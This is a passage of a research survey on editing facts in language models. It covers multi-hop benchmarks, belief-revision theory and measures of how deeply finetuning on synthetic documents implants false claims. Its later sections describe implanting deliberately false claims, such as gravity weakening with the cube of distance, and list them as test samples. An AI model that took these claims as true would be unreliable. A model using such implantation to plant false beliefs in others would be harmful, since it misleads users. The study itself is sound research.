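*MQuAKE* (2023) focuses on questions that require a chain of facts. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the UK prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. Each question combines two to four Wikidata facts, and GPT-3.5 wrote three phrasings of it. A model passes if it answers any of the three correctly. The dataset contains only facts that GPT-J could recall one at a time, so GPT-J knew the linking facts before the edit. Models were tested both with and without written reasoning.

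*MQuAKE* reports that GPT-J, answering directly, got 43.4% of the chained questions right before any editing and 7.6% after edits with ROME. Before editing, GPT-J knew every fact in these chains but still failed on more than half of them, so failing to combine two facts is common even when neither has been edited.

### Why prompting did better than changing weights

Cohen and colleagues also tried stating the new fact in the prompt. In their template, the Darrieux edit would read "Imagine that English would have been the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux". This method scored more than 10 points higher than ROME on GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights) and 29 points higher on LLaMA (7 billion weights).

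Part of this lead comes from ROME damaging other facts, not from the prompt propagating the edit better. On LLaMA, for edits to popular subjects, the prompt scored 57.2% on logical consequences and ROME scored 22.0%. The gap was wider on relation specificity, which measures whether other facts about the same person are preserved, at 78.0% against 20.6%. The prompt avoids this damage because it doesn't change the model's weights.

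A second explanation is that models may retrieve some facts from layers that the edit didn't change. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* reports that when a question only implies its subject, models tend to retrieve the fact from deeper layers than when the question names the subject. Most editing methods change the shallower layers. The question about *The Earrings of Madame de…* never mentions Darrieux, so the model must first work out who the star was. By then, the computation may have passed the edited layers, and the deeper ones may still yield "French". Stating the new fact in the prompt avoids this problem because the model can attend to that statement in every layer.

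Wrong answers also differed in kind. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures for each combination of model and method:

| Model | Method | Old answer | No answer, e.g. "unknown" | Some other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX | ROME | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-NeoX | Prompt | 10% | 65% | 25% |
| LLaMA | ROME | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |
| LLaMA | Prompt | 11% | 71% | 18% |

After ROME edits, these models gave the old answer in less than a quarter of their failures. More often they gave neither the old answer nor the new one, so a failure to propagate doesn't necessarily mean that the old belief is intact. The prompt mostly led the models to decline to answer, which is arguably reasonable when a false premise leaves the rest of the story open, although the benchmark counts it as an error.

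### Errors in MQuAKE's own questions

Some of the low scores on MQuAKE came from faulty items. Many papers use a subset of 3,000 items and apply the edits for all of them at once. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that in this setting, edits from other items invalidate the expected answers to 998 questions. If one item changes an actor's citizenship and another relies on his real citizenship, no model can give the expected answer to both.

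*MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) audits the dataset more fully and reaches the same number. The number of conflicting items depends heavily on how many items researchers edit together, falling from 265 when they edit 1,000 to zero when they edit one at a time. The paper also reports a few direct contradictions, such as edits that make both Nintendo and Fiat the producer of the Ford Mustang.

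Another error, which affects single edits too, is that all three phrasings of the question leave out part of the chain in 672 of the 3,000 items. One item is meant to be about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but its questions are only about Mohler's own religion. An edit that gives him a new employer changes the expected answer but not the correct answer to the questions as written.

In their audit, Zhong and colleagues count an unedited item as contaminated if an edit would change its answer. With just 100 items edited, they find that 67% of the subset is contaminated, as is 76% of a companion dataset about real changes over time. This contamination doesn't affect the original results, because the original procedure tested only edited items. It matters to researchers who want to test edited and unedited items together, as Zhong and colleagues recommend.

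MQuAKE's first authors confirmed the findings and released a corrected subset, which removes the conflicts between edited items but keeps the incomplete questions. Those questions make up 22% of the subset and 31% of the full dataset, so they can't explain all of GPT-J's drop of about 36 points, from 43.4% to 7.6%.

The errors matter more for methods that work well, because a method that gets few chains right has few correct answers that could be wrongly marked as incorrect. Zhong and colleagues tested methods on the original subset and on their corrected version, using 1,000 edited items and Vicuna-7B. MeLLo, the method that came with MQuAKE, scored 14.4% on the original and 14.6% on the corrected version. Their own method, GWalk, went from 36.1% to 57.4%.

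### Three causes of failure

Suppose a model has been edited to change Darrieux's native language from French, but it still answers that the star of *The Earrings of Madame de…* grew up speaking French. The edit may have failed, in which case the model would also answer "French" when asked about Darrieux by name. The model may be unable to identify Darrieux as the film's star. Or it may have both facts but fail to combine them, which is the only one of the three that is a failure of propagation.

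The control is to ask the edited model for each fact on its own, in the same format as the chained question:

| "What was Darrieux's mother tongue?" | "Who starred in *The Earrings of Madame de…*?" | Cause of the wrong answer to the chain |
|---|---|---|
| French | Either answer | The edit didn't take |
| English | Someone else | The linking fact is missing |
| English | Darrieux | The model didn't combine the facts |

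Asking for the linking fact only before the edit isn't enough, because the edit may damage it. RippleEdits gives a rough idea of how often this happens. On GPT-2 XL, the three editing methods scored only 34 to 39% on relation specificity, which tests questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) has the right controls. It scores GPT-J separately on a rewording of the edited fact, on the unedited fact and on the two-step question. It also separates 240 chains that begin with the edited fact from 359 that end with it, which matters if models look up the two steps in different layers.

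If a model gets both single facts right but the chain wrong, the same model also needs to be tested on chains made entirely of facts from ordinary training. Without this baseline, a general weakness at combining facts would look like a defect of the edit. GPT-J's baseline on MQuAKE is 43.4%.

A model can also reach the right answer through a wrong step, so *PokeMQA* (2023) proposes a stricter score that counts a chain only if every intermediate answer is correct. To be scored this way, the model must write out its steps in a fixed form, which changes the task. Once it has written "The star was Danielle Darrieux", the next step is the ordinary question about her mother tongue, and a bare link from her name to "English" is enough to answer it. A correct chain is therefore weaker evidence of integration when the model writes out the steps than when it gives only the final answer.

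Failure is more serious, however, when the model reasons in writing, since even someone who needs pen and paper should reach the right conclusion from what they believe. *Propagation and Pitfalls*, which tests edits with six kinds of everyday reasoning, found such failures and reported that edited models had mostly updated the individual facts but struggled to recall them while reasoning in writing.

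### Recent scores on chained questions

In September 2026, Jung and colleagues tested edited models on chained questions from MQuAKE-Remastered after a long sequence of edits. One edit changes the origin of jazz to Indonesia, and the chained question asks where the music genre played by Hamid Drake, a jazz musician, was created. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 18.4% of the chained questions correctly after editing with GLIME and 7.9% after editing with AlphaEdit. Answers were limited to 16 tokens, too few for the models to write out their reasoning.

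GRACE is a useful baseline because it had almost no effect on the edited facts in free generation. It still scored 6.0% on the chains, so a method can apparently score a few points without a successful edit. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRACE scored 7.9% and AlphaEdit 8.1%, so AlphaEdit's result there is not evidence of propagation.

The low scores don't show that the models failed to combine facts, either. In free generation, the model edited with GLIME gave the new answer to 80.0% of paraphrases and the expected answer to 37.9% of the locality questions. Those questions concern single facts outside the edits, and the published example, about the type of music Hamid Drake plays, happens to be the linking fact for the jazz chain. Suppose that the model knew linking facts at this rate and combined its facts perfectly. For a chain with one edited fact and k linking facts, the expected accuracy would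 be

$$0.800 \times 0.379^{k}$$

or about 30% for two-step chains, 11% for three-step chains and 4% for four-step chains. An equal mixture averages 15%, and the observed score was 18.4%. The same calculation for AlphaEdit gives between 4 and 5%, below the observed 7.9%. This is a rough estimate. It treats the facts as independent, and the locality questions may be easier or harder than the real links. But missing facts alone could produce scores this low, and only the control questions, asked item by item, would settle the matter.

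Jung and colleagues report a second portability score, on which GLIME got 63.3% and AlphaEdit 43.4%. This score comes from multiple-choice questions about the edited fact itself. Like the self-assessment questions of Gu and colleagues, these test the same fact in another format, so a model can pass even if it gets the fact's consequences wrong.

Systems that store edits outside the model do much better on chains. In GWalk, the model explicitly splits the question into a series of relations. At each step, the system looks for a matching edited fact in a small graph. If there is none, the model answers from its own knowledge. On a 6,334-item version of the corrected dataset, with all the edits stored, Zhong and colleagues report 54.4% for GWalk with Mistral-7B and 21.3% for MeLLo.

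PokeMQA trains some of its components on multi-step questions, and little of what they learn seems to carry over to new ones. With Vicuna-7B, it answered 30.8% of the edited questions in the training split but only 3.3% of those in the test split. GWalk, which needs no training, also dropped, from 62.1% to 44.6%, so harder test questions explain part of the difference. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing via Critic-Guided Multi-Agent Reasoning* describes the usual step-by-step retrieval as brittle, because a small error at one step can spoil the rest.

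Even a perfect score from such a system would be little evidence that the model's belief had changed. If the graph contains "Darrieux, mother tongue, English", the system can return the right answer whatever the model itself has stored about her.

### Concepts and their instances

An edit can also change a general concept, which should change what counts as an instance of it. In *RelEdit*, Niu, Peng and colleagues (2025) built 452 edits that each replace one concept's definition with another's. For example, an edit might redefine "gender" as "a group of sports teams that compete against each other". "Male" should then no longer count as an instance of gender, while instances of the other concept should. They tested this with yes-or-no questions about whether an instance belongs to the category. They used only instances that the models had classified correctly before the edits, so the models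 already had the necessary facts.

They score the two changes separately, and a model that always says yes gets 0% for dropping old instances and 100% for accepting new ones. GPT-2 XL edited with MEND comes very close to this, with 0.2% and 98.2%. It's more informative to compare how often a model says yes to each group. These are the results for LLaMA-2-7B when the two concepts belong to the same broader category, with the first score converted into the share of old instances that the model still accepts:

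| Method | Gives the new definition | Still accepts old instances | Accepts new instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.7% | 59.3% | 19.5% |
| MEMIT | 96.9% | 65.9% | 25.7% |
| New definition in the prompt | 89.4% | 93.1% | 38.5% |
| MICE | 92.3% | 81.7% | 45.6% |

Niu and colleagues propose MICE, which retrieves stored definitions and adds them to the question. With every method, the model accepted the old instances far more often than the new ones, although it could nearly always give the new definition. With MICE, it accepted 26 percentage points more of the new instances than with ROME, but also 22 points more of the old ones, so most of MICE's apparent advantage on this model comes from accepting more instances of both kinds. MICE did better on GPT-J, which accepted 97.7% of the new instances and 82.6% of the old ones.

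These edits are an odd test of belief, though. A person who is told that "gender" now means a sports league learns a new use of the word, and may keep answering questions about gender in the ordinary sense. A model that still calls "male" a gender could be doing the same.

### Edits that spread too far

*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined how far edits spread through hierarchies of related knowledge, which GPT-4o generated for economics, physics, history and biology. In one hierarchy, the root is the nature of the DNA double helix, the intermediate level is its effect on molecular biology, and a leaf is the year of its discovery. Luo and colleagues used AlphaEdit to edit each level in models from six families, ranging from 1 billion to 123 billion weights. They then asked the models several kinds of question, including reversed and multi-step ones.

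Editing tended to alter related knowledge unintentionally, especially when the edit was near the root. Unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge, mostly failed to affect knowledge beyond its target. More training data didn't always help, because it could make the updated facts contradict the model's other knowledge.

The models chose from four options, so they could answer correctly without showing any reasoning. Luo and colleagues checked the questions against the hierarchy, which ensures that the hierarchy contains the links but not that each model knew them. A wrong answer to a multi-step question could therefore still have any of the three causes.

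Spreading too far is compatible with the earlier finding that edits don't propagate. An edit can change a model's answers about Darrieux's films and family without making any of them consistent with an English mother tongue. RippleEdits showed the same pattern, since most of the failures after ROME were new errors or refusals to answer. Counting how many related answers changed is therefore a poor measure of propagation, because the new answers also have to follow from the edit.

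### Short chains with one right answer

Passing all these tests would be much better evidence of a changed belief than passing paraphrase tests, because the edit contains none of the answers to the compositional questions. However, the questions in RippleEdits reach at most two steps from the edited fact, and those in MQuAKE at most four. Both also use a small set of relations, 54 in RippleEdits and 37 in MQuAKE, so a method can become good at these relations without improving at inference in general.

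The benchmarks also test only consequences chosen in advance, using questions that lead to them. A model that names England as the country where Darrieux's mother tongue originated has used the new fact when a question required it. It may still describe her as a child in Bordeaux who spoke only French at home, without noting any conflict. A chain with one correct answer can't detect this, because the conflict has several reasonable resolutions: she had English parents, she moved to Bordeaux later than the biographies say, or the new claim is wrong.

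## Deciding which other beliefs ought to change

The edit changes Darrieux's mother tongue to English without specifying how she acquired it. She may have been born in England, or in Bordeaux to English parents, or in Bordeaux to French parents who left her with an English nanny. If the edited model still answers that she was born in Bordeaux, an evaluator can't tell from the edit alone whether to count that as good locality or failed propagation.

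Formal definitions of the tests take for granted which other beliefs ought to change. The definitions in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025), for example, simply refer to "unrelated" entries and "semantically equivalent" inputs.

A new fact can be true in several ways, which Hase and colleagues call the problem of many possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. The philosopher David Lewis proposed picking the possible world most similar to the actual one, but it is often unclear which world that is. Even simple edits raise this problem. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, there would be many possible addresses and little reason to prefer one.

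### The theory of belief revision

Philosophers and computer scientists have studied such choices for decades. The dominant theory is AGM, which takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences K that contains everything that follows logically from it. Expansion, K + p, adds a sentence p and its consequences and removes nothing. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and enough else that p no longer follows. Revision, K ∗ p, adds p but keeps the whole consistent, and the standard construction combines the other two operations:

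$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

For the Darrieux edit, p is "her mother tongue was English". The believer must first give up "her mother tongue was not English", which follows from two other beliefs, that her mother tongue was French and that she had only one. Dropping either is enough, so the believer could still think it was French by supposing that she grew up bilingual.

AGM has six basic postulates for revision, and most of them resemble an editing test:

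| Postulate | Requirement | Nearest editing test |
|---|---|---|
| Success | K ∗ p contains p | Efficacy |
| Extensionality | Logically equivalent inputs give the same result | Generalisation |
| Closure | K ∗ p contains everything that follows from it | Propagation |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p contains nothing that isn't in K + p | Locality |
| Vacuity | If K doesn't rule out p, K ∗ p equals K + p | Locality |
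| Consistency | K ∗ p is consistent unless p contradicts itself | None |

Unlike efficacy, which measures what a model outputs, success concerns what someone believes. It is also the most disputed of the six, because a person may reasonably find some claims too implausible to accept on any evidence. In a variant called credibility-limited revision, the believer accepts only credible inputs and otherwise changes nothing. A model that worked this way might reject the false claim about Darrieux and score zero on efficacy.

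To test extensionality, a researcher would edit two copies of a model with equivalent but differently worded sentences and check that the copies agree on everything. Generalisation tests vary the wording of the question instead. ROME would probably fail the extensionality test, since it changes a fact in only one direction.

No person or model could satisfy closure, because every set of beliefs has infinitely many consequences. The philosopher Isaac Levi therefore read K as what someone is committed to believing, not what they believe. A propagation benchmark samples a few of these commitments. Closure covers only strict consequences, so it doesn't require any particular belief about what language Darrieux's mother spoke.

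Minimal change and locality match least closely. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* describes the postulates as an attempt to capture the intuition of minimal change, and they do so when the new belief fits the old ones. But CounterFact edits contradict what the model believes. This makes K + p inconsistent, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so Inclusion rules nothing out. Vacuity doesn't apply. Someone who reacted to the news about Darrieux by forgetting everything except that her mother tongue was English, and what follows from it, would satisfy all six postulates but rightly fail a locality test.

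AGM theorists fill this gap with entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how firmly the believer should hold on to them. Laws of nature, for example, usually rank above single facts because they explain more. But the ranking comes from the believer, not from the new information. *Revisable Justified Belief* (2015) points out that AGM supplies axioms instead of a procedure, so many different ways of revising beliefs satisfy them.

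In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob infers that Smith will vote for the subsidy from two basic beliefs, that the party will support it and that she will vote for it if and only if the party does. When both learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote in favour, and Bob now expects her not to. Both have revised their beliefs correctly. A test could likewise need different answer keys for two edited language models, even if they gave identical answers before the edit.

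The usual tests don't measure whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. Such a test could be useful here because researchers would have to specify far fewer correct answers in advance. They could ask the edited model where Darrieux was born, what language her parents spoke and how she learned French, and check only whether the answers fit together, so any of the explanations above would pass.

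AGM also assumes that the world has stayed the same and only the information is new. *Updates in Answer Set Programming* reports Katsuno and Mendelzon's argument that the postulates suit this case but not news that the world has changed. Editing datasets mix the two cases. If an edit changes Tim Cook's employer from Apple to Amazon, he may have changed jobs, in which case he once worked at Apple, or the model may have been wrong about him all along. The triple is the same in both cases, but the right answers about his past differ.

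### Which beliefs to hold fixed

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, use the term "deduction anchor" for the old beliefs that someone assumes stay true throughout an edit. Suppose that an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Tokyo. With no anchor, it doesn't follow that the tower is in Japan, because that also requires the belief that Tokyo is in Japan. An anchor that includes everything not in direct conflict with the edit contains both "Tokyo is in Japan" and "the Eiffel Tower is in France", which lead to conflicting answers about which country the tower is in. Liu, Yu and colleagues argue that editing research has implicitly relied on one of these two extremes, and they attribute the second to RippleEdits. A usable anchor lies somewhere in between, and a triple doesn't specify which beliefs belong in it.

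They also tested how unedited models respond to such gaps. They stated in the prompt that one city was near another in a different country, then asked which country the first city was in. The models became less confident in their answers, and those that reason better appeared to lose more confidence. Losing some confidence in nearby facts may therefore be a sensible response to an unexplained edit, although a locality test would count it as damage.

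### A worked update in probabilities

AGM treats belief as all or nothing, whereas Bayesian theories give each belief a credence, a probability between 0 and 1, and update it by the rules of probability. Hase and colleagues adopt the Bayesian approach as their standard. The usual argument for following these rules is that someone whose credences break them will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

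In their example, a model learns that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate, and the question is how likely it should now think it that the species is venomous. They give no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose that the model's credence in "vertebrate" was 10%, and that it takes 5% of vertebrates and 20% of invertebrates to be venomous. Before the edit, its credence in "venomous" should be

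$$0.10 \times 0.05 + 0.90 \times 0.20 = 0.185$$

If the edit raises "vertebrate" to 95%, leaving a little doubt, this becomes

$$0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.0575$$

The credence should fall from 18.5% to about 6%. A model that stayed at 18.5% would have failed to propagate the edit, and one that dropped to zero would have lowered its credence too far. An ordinary benchmark couldn't detect either mistake, because the most probable answer is "not venomous" in all three cases.

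Suppose a second model believes that only 2% of invertebrates are venomous and otherwise agrees with the first. Its credence should rise from 2.3% to about 4.9%. The same edit should make the first model less inclined to expect venom and the second more inclined, so we can't determine the correct answer without knowing what the model believed before the edit.

Asking experts for the right number doesn't solve the problem. They may reasonably disagree, and people are bad at putting numbers on very uncertain matters. If half of them said 2% and half said 40%, the average would be 21%, which none of them believes.

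### Twelve open problems

These difficulties belong to a list of twelve that Hase and colleagues set out in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*:

| Group | Problem | What is unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the task | 1. Background beliefs | The right conclusion depends on what the model already believed |
| | 2. Many possible worlds | An edit may fit several states of the world |
| | 3. Complete corrigibility | Drastic edits have consequences that nobody can list |
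| | 4. Missing context | The edit comes without a source, evidence or conversation |
| | 5. Coherence at all cost | How much computation should go into keeping beliefs consistent |
| Building benchmarks | 6. Labelling entailments | How far one fact should raise or lower the probability of another |
| | 7. Vague claims | Many test statements have no definite truth value |
| | 8. Correcting errors | Tests must target mistakes that a particular model makes |
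| Assuming editable beliefs | 9. Agent or simulator | Whose beliefs an edit changes |
| | 10. Agent or database | Whether consistency is the model's job at all |
| | 11. No learned way to update | Why a few training steps should amount to rational revision |
| | 12. Editing credences | Where a model expresses its confidence |

They illustrate the role of background beliefs with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so seeing a green apple is evidence that all ravens are black, which seems absurd. The strength of this evidence depends on how many objects remain unseen. If every raven seen so far was black and only one object in the world remained unseen, finding that it was a green apple would prove that all ravens are black, but if a great many objects remained unseen, the apple would be very weak evidence.

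Corrigibility here means that a model accepts any edit its developers want to make. The hardest test would be to edit a belief on which many others depend, but such edits are also the hardest to score. If a model is edited to believe that the moon is made of cheese, it is unclear whether it should also believe that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and told the public it was rock. Darrieux's mother tongue is an easier case because little else depends on it.

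Missing context also matters in the dispute over Success. A developer may want a model to accept every trusted correction but resist false claims from users and training meant to remove its safeguards. Editing tests don't distinguish these situations, so they score resisting an edit as a failure even when resisting would be better.

Making beliefs coherent takes computation. This is partly a practical problem, because researchers compare editing methods without giving them equal amounts of it. It also limits how much propagation to expect. A person who hears something odd about an actress thinks about it only briefly, and a model that acts in the world would also have better uses for its computation than working out every implication.

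Vagueness is the easiest benchmark problem to see in existing data. zsRE includes "Los Angeles is known for its food", with the label "false", and CounterFact gives Tom Hanks a single profession, although a web search lists 13. Correcting errors gets harder as models improve, because their remaining mistakes are mainly on difficult questions, which have few reliable labels. Hase and colleagues suggest using events from after a model's training data ends, but note that correcting an old misunderstanding may differ from adding news.

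The last problem is that a model can express 80% confidence in two ways. It can give "English" a probability of 80%, or it can give a probability near 100% to writing "English, I am 80% sure". An edit might raise the probability of "English" to 95% without changing the percentage the model writes. Nobody knows which of the two better reflects what a chat model believes, so a researcher who follows the Bayesian standard still has to choose what to measure.

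### A language model compared with an exact reasoner

Hase and colleagues responded by building a small world in which the right credences are known. They wrote facts from Wikidata in a simple artificial language, for example "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture", and made some properties depend on others. Where someone studied affects their likely occupation, and place of birth affects citizenship. The ten relations form five such pairs.

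The corpus contains 100,000 true facts about 47,000 subjects, spread over 1.26 million documents and 204 million tokens. It is deliberately noisy. Each fact appears in ten sentences, at least six of which name the correct object, while the rest may name a different one. Other sentences say that a statement is true or false, or join statements with "and", "or" and "not". The team trained a language model with 83 million weights from scratch on this corpus, for a billion tokens in total, until it had memorised more than 90% of the facts.

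The exact reasoner is a Bayesian model fitted to the same corpus. For a basic fact, it counts how often each object appears and adds one to every count, so that no object starts at zero. For a dependent fact, it averages over the possibilities, just as in the venom example:

$$p(\text{occupation}) = \sum_{\text{school}} p(\text{occupation} \mid \text{school})\; p(\text{school})$$

The reasoner receives each edit as new observations, just enough to bring the new claim's probability to at least 95%. Its updated credences are the correct answers for the edited language model. The team edited that model with 40 steps of LoRA finetuning that made a rank-one change to the feed-forward matrices, a method very similar to ROME.

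There were 5,000 test cases. Half of the edits reinforced a true fact and half contradicted one. The table gives the share of questions on which the language model's answer matched the reasoner's, with a separate count for edits that should have changed the answer about a dependent fact:

| Question | All edits: before | All edits: after | Dependent answer should change: before | Dependent answer should change: after |
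|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 96% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Another fact about the same subject | 93% | 76% | 97% | 1% |
| The same relation, another subject | 92% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| Another relation, another subject | 92% | 92% | 98% | 98% |

These edits score almost perfectly on efficacy and locality. But when a dependent answer should have changed, it changed correctly only 1% of the time. For example, one edit changed Grace Stone Coates's place of education to San Salvador University. That should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the edited model's answer didn't reflect this.

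The model's probabilities show the same failure. Their average gap from the reasoner's shrank from 0.20 to 0.04 on the edited fact but grew from 0.34 to 0.59 on these dependent facts.

Hase and colleagues also checked whether the model's probabilities agreed with one another, which requires no outside reasoner. The probability of an object after "Grace Stone Coates educated at" should equal the probability of "true" after the full statement. Over all edits, the gap between the two averaged 0.40 before editing and 0.52 after. So the edit changed what the model wrote without a matching change in which statements it labeled true, a pattern that also appeared in the true-or-false tests on Qwen2.5-7B. The errors for "not", "and" and "or" were between 0.21 and 0.34 before the edits, because the model had never learned what these words mean, and they barely changed afterward.

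The 1% is similarly weak evidence about editing. A model can answer accurately before the edit by memorising each person's school and occupation separately, without learning that one bears on the other. It would then have no learned connection through which editing one could change the other. Introducing an invented person with a known school and asking for their occupation would show whether the model had learned the dependence.

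The reasoner's assumptions also affect the size of the gaps. If an object appears in six of ten sentences and there are ten candidates, adding one to every count gives that object a probability of 7/20, or 35%, whereas a language model that reproduced the frequencies would give it 60%. Some of the disagreement before editing may therefore come from the choice of prior. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that other Bayesian models would be reasonable, and that theirs had an advantage because it was given the dependencies between properties.

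They also acknowledge that a larger language model might do better, but leave that to future work. No one appears to have published such an extension by October 2026. The closest later work, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), compares language models with a Bayesian standard when the evidence is in the prompt, not after an edit to the weights. It first checks whether a model's probabilities for future political, economic and technological events are coherent, because comparing incoherent probabilities with a Bayesian answer means little. The 1% is therefore still a result about one editing method on one very small model.

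### Writing the answer key in advance

The practical alternative is to specify what follows from an edit. Liu, Yu and colleagues did this by replacing bare CounterFact edits with descriptions of events. They used GPT-3.5-turbo to discard edits that couldn't happen as future events, write a description for each of the rest, and produce five questions with answers for each description. One of the five had to be unanswerable from the description, with "I don't know" as the right answer. This credits a model for identifying what the edit leaves open, which most benchmarks can't do. When the descriptions were in the prompt, an unedited Llama-2-7B-chat answered the questions with more certainty than with the bare facts. But the filter would presumably exclude the Darrieux edit, because no future event can change anyone's mother tongue.

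The universe context in synthetic document finetuning (SDF) can also describe the past. Slocum and colleagues use it partly because an edit's consequences are otherwise underspecified. The bare edit about Darrieux doesn't determine which related answers should change. If the context says she was born in Bordeaux to English parents, the model should now answer that her mother spoke English and still answer that she was born in Bordeaux.

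The researchers mark responses less strictly than such a key would allow. Claude 4 Sonnet judges whether each response fits the implanted claim or the true one better, and the researchers skip ambiguous responses. A model that explained Darrieux's English by a childhood in London would contradict the context but would probably still count as believing the claim. This leniency is reasonable for testing whether the model adopted the claim, but it means a high score is not evidence that the model adopted the rest of the described world.

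The larger problem is that the test no longer measures how the model revises its own beliefs. The writer of the context has already decided which old beliefs to keep, so a model that places English-speaking parents in Bordeaux may only be repeating its documents. For many purposes this is enough, since a developer who wants a model to act on a claim may not care how its beliefs became consistent. But passing the test is weak evidence that a model could adjust its beliefs to a correction whose consequences nobody had worked out for it. The approach also requires describing a world in which the claim is true, which is much harder for a moral judgement than for a fact about an actress.

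Training two copies of the model on documents with different backstories would help to separate the effects of the story from inferences drawn from the claim. One set of documents could give Darrieux English parents in Bordeaux, and the other a childhood in London. Any differences between the copies' answers would come from the backstories. If the copies agreed on something that neither set mentioned, such as which language she would count in, that answer would more probably come from the claim itself.

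Another option is to use the model's answers from before the edit as the standard. A researcher could ask the unedited model where Darrieux was probably born if her mother tongue was English, record the probabilities, and compare them with those the edited model gives when asked only where she was born. Hase and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Betz and Richardson that used a standard of this kind, comparing a model's later probabilities with its earlier ones. This standard would rely on the model's background beliefs, which a universe context overrides. It would also carry over any mistakes in them, so the edited model could match its earlier answers exactly and still be wrong about what an English mother tongue implies.

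## Testing whether the model uses and defends the new belief

In the tests so far, researchers ask the edited model for a fact. But a belief also affects what someone does when nobody has mentioned the subject, and how they respond when somebody disputes it. For the Darrieux edit, a researcher could ask the model to organise a day of press interviews for her in London and see whether it hires an interpreter. The researcher could then tell the model that her biographers call her a native French speaker, and see how it responds.

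Slocum and colleagues used such situations to measure belief depth, which they divide into three parts. Generality is whether the model uses the claim in related tasks and reasoning. Robustness is whether the model keeps the claim when it examines its own views or faces objections. Internal representation is whether the model's activations for the claim resemble its activations for genuine knowledge. They compared synthetic document finetuning (SDF), AlphaEdit and a persuasive system prompt, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open chat model.

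### Twenty-four false claims

The team implanted 24 claims, one at a time, and graded each by how much of the model's existing knowledge conflicted with it. The cutoff in the table is the date when the model's training data end.

| Grade | Claims | Example | Knowledge against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science or history |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
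| Before the cutoff | 5 | In 2022, the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from LIV Golf | Reports in the training data |
| After the cutoff | 5 | President Trump dropped his April 2025 tariff plan within days | None |

One of the egregious claims is that professional bakers heat the oven to 450°F (about 230°C) for a cake, whereas ordinary recipes use 350°F (about 175°C). In the same invented world, they use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract.

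Scores for events after the cutoff are weak evidence of a changed belief. Slocum and colleagues chose real events that had surprised people and made the false version one in which the event didn't happen, so the unedited model often already rated the false version as more likely. The scores also leave out refusals, and the unedited model declined to answer half of the open questions in this grade, while the finetuned model declined a fifth. One of the "false" claims in the published list, about attacks on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, describes something that happened. The other three grades are a better test because the model had something to unlearn.

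The more plausible a claim was to the unedited model, the better SDF generally implanted it. When the team gave that model the true and false versions as two options, the log-probability it assigned to the false one explained close to 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. The model's plausibility ratings from 1 to 10 were a weaker predictor.

### Recipes, safety rules and rough estimates

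The researchers tested generality in three ways. For the cake claim, they gave the model practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or building a web page with a recipe. They also asked it a causal question about temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakery kitchens, without mentioning the claim. Finally, they asked for Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations built from a chain of guesses, such as how much bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. That amount depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

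Prompted models and SDF models used the implanted claims in all three tests, though less often in practical tasks when the claim was egregious. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not use them. The SDF result is more surprising because the training documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, don't resemble a request for oven code. SDF models also gave the implanted answer as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, although all the training documents were in English.

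One set of published transcripts suggests that a model can mention a claim without relying on it. The implanted claim was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices matching ratios from the Fibonacci sequence, a discovery credited to an invented Dr Elena Marconi. Each model was asked for the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes in the northeastern United States that combine psychology and quantitative finance. The SDF model's answer cited the invented research as a reason for growth and gave a figure of $66 million. The prompted model's answer also cited the research but gave $23.0 million, close to the $23.4 million from the AlphaEdit model, whose answer never mentioned it. So the claim appeared in the prompted model's answer without visibly affecting the figure. There is only one transcript per method, however, so the SDF model's higher figure could also be chance. Comparing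 the figures over many runs, with and without the edit, would measure use more directly.

The actual score depends only on Claude 4 Sonnet's verdicts and leaves out the responses that it judged ambiguous. If F responses fit the false account and T fit the true one, the score is

$$\text{Implanted belief rate} = \frac{F}{F + T}$$

For the Fermi estimates, the judge is told to class a response as ambiguous if it mentions no detail that separates the two accounts, and ambiguous responses are left out of the rate. If a model writes 100 bakery budgets, of which 24 mention the false 450°F, 6 mention the true 350°F and 70 mention neither, the rate is 24/30, or 80%. For the causal questions, the judge is told to count silence about the false claim as agreement with the truth, so the same 100 responses would score 24%. The rates from the two tests are not comparable. Slocum and colleagues don't report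 how many responses they discarded, except for the refusals on recent events, or whether human readers agreed with the judge.

The same rules applied to all three methods, so the discarding probably doesn't explain why AlphaEdit did so much worse. But it makes a high rate hard to interpret as a share of all the occasions when the model could have used the claim.

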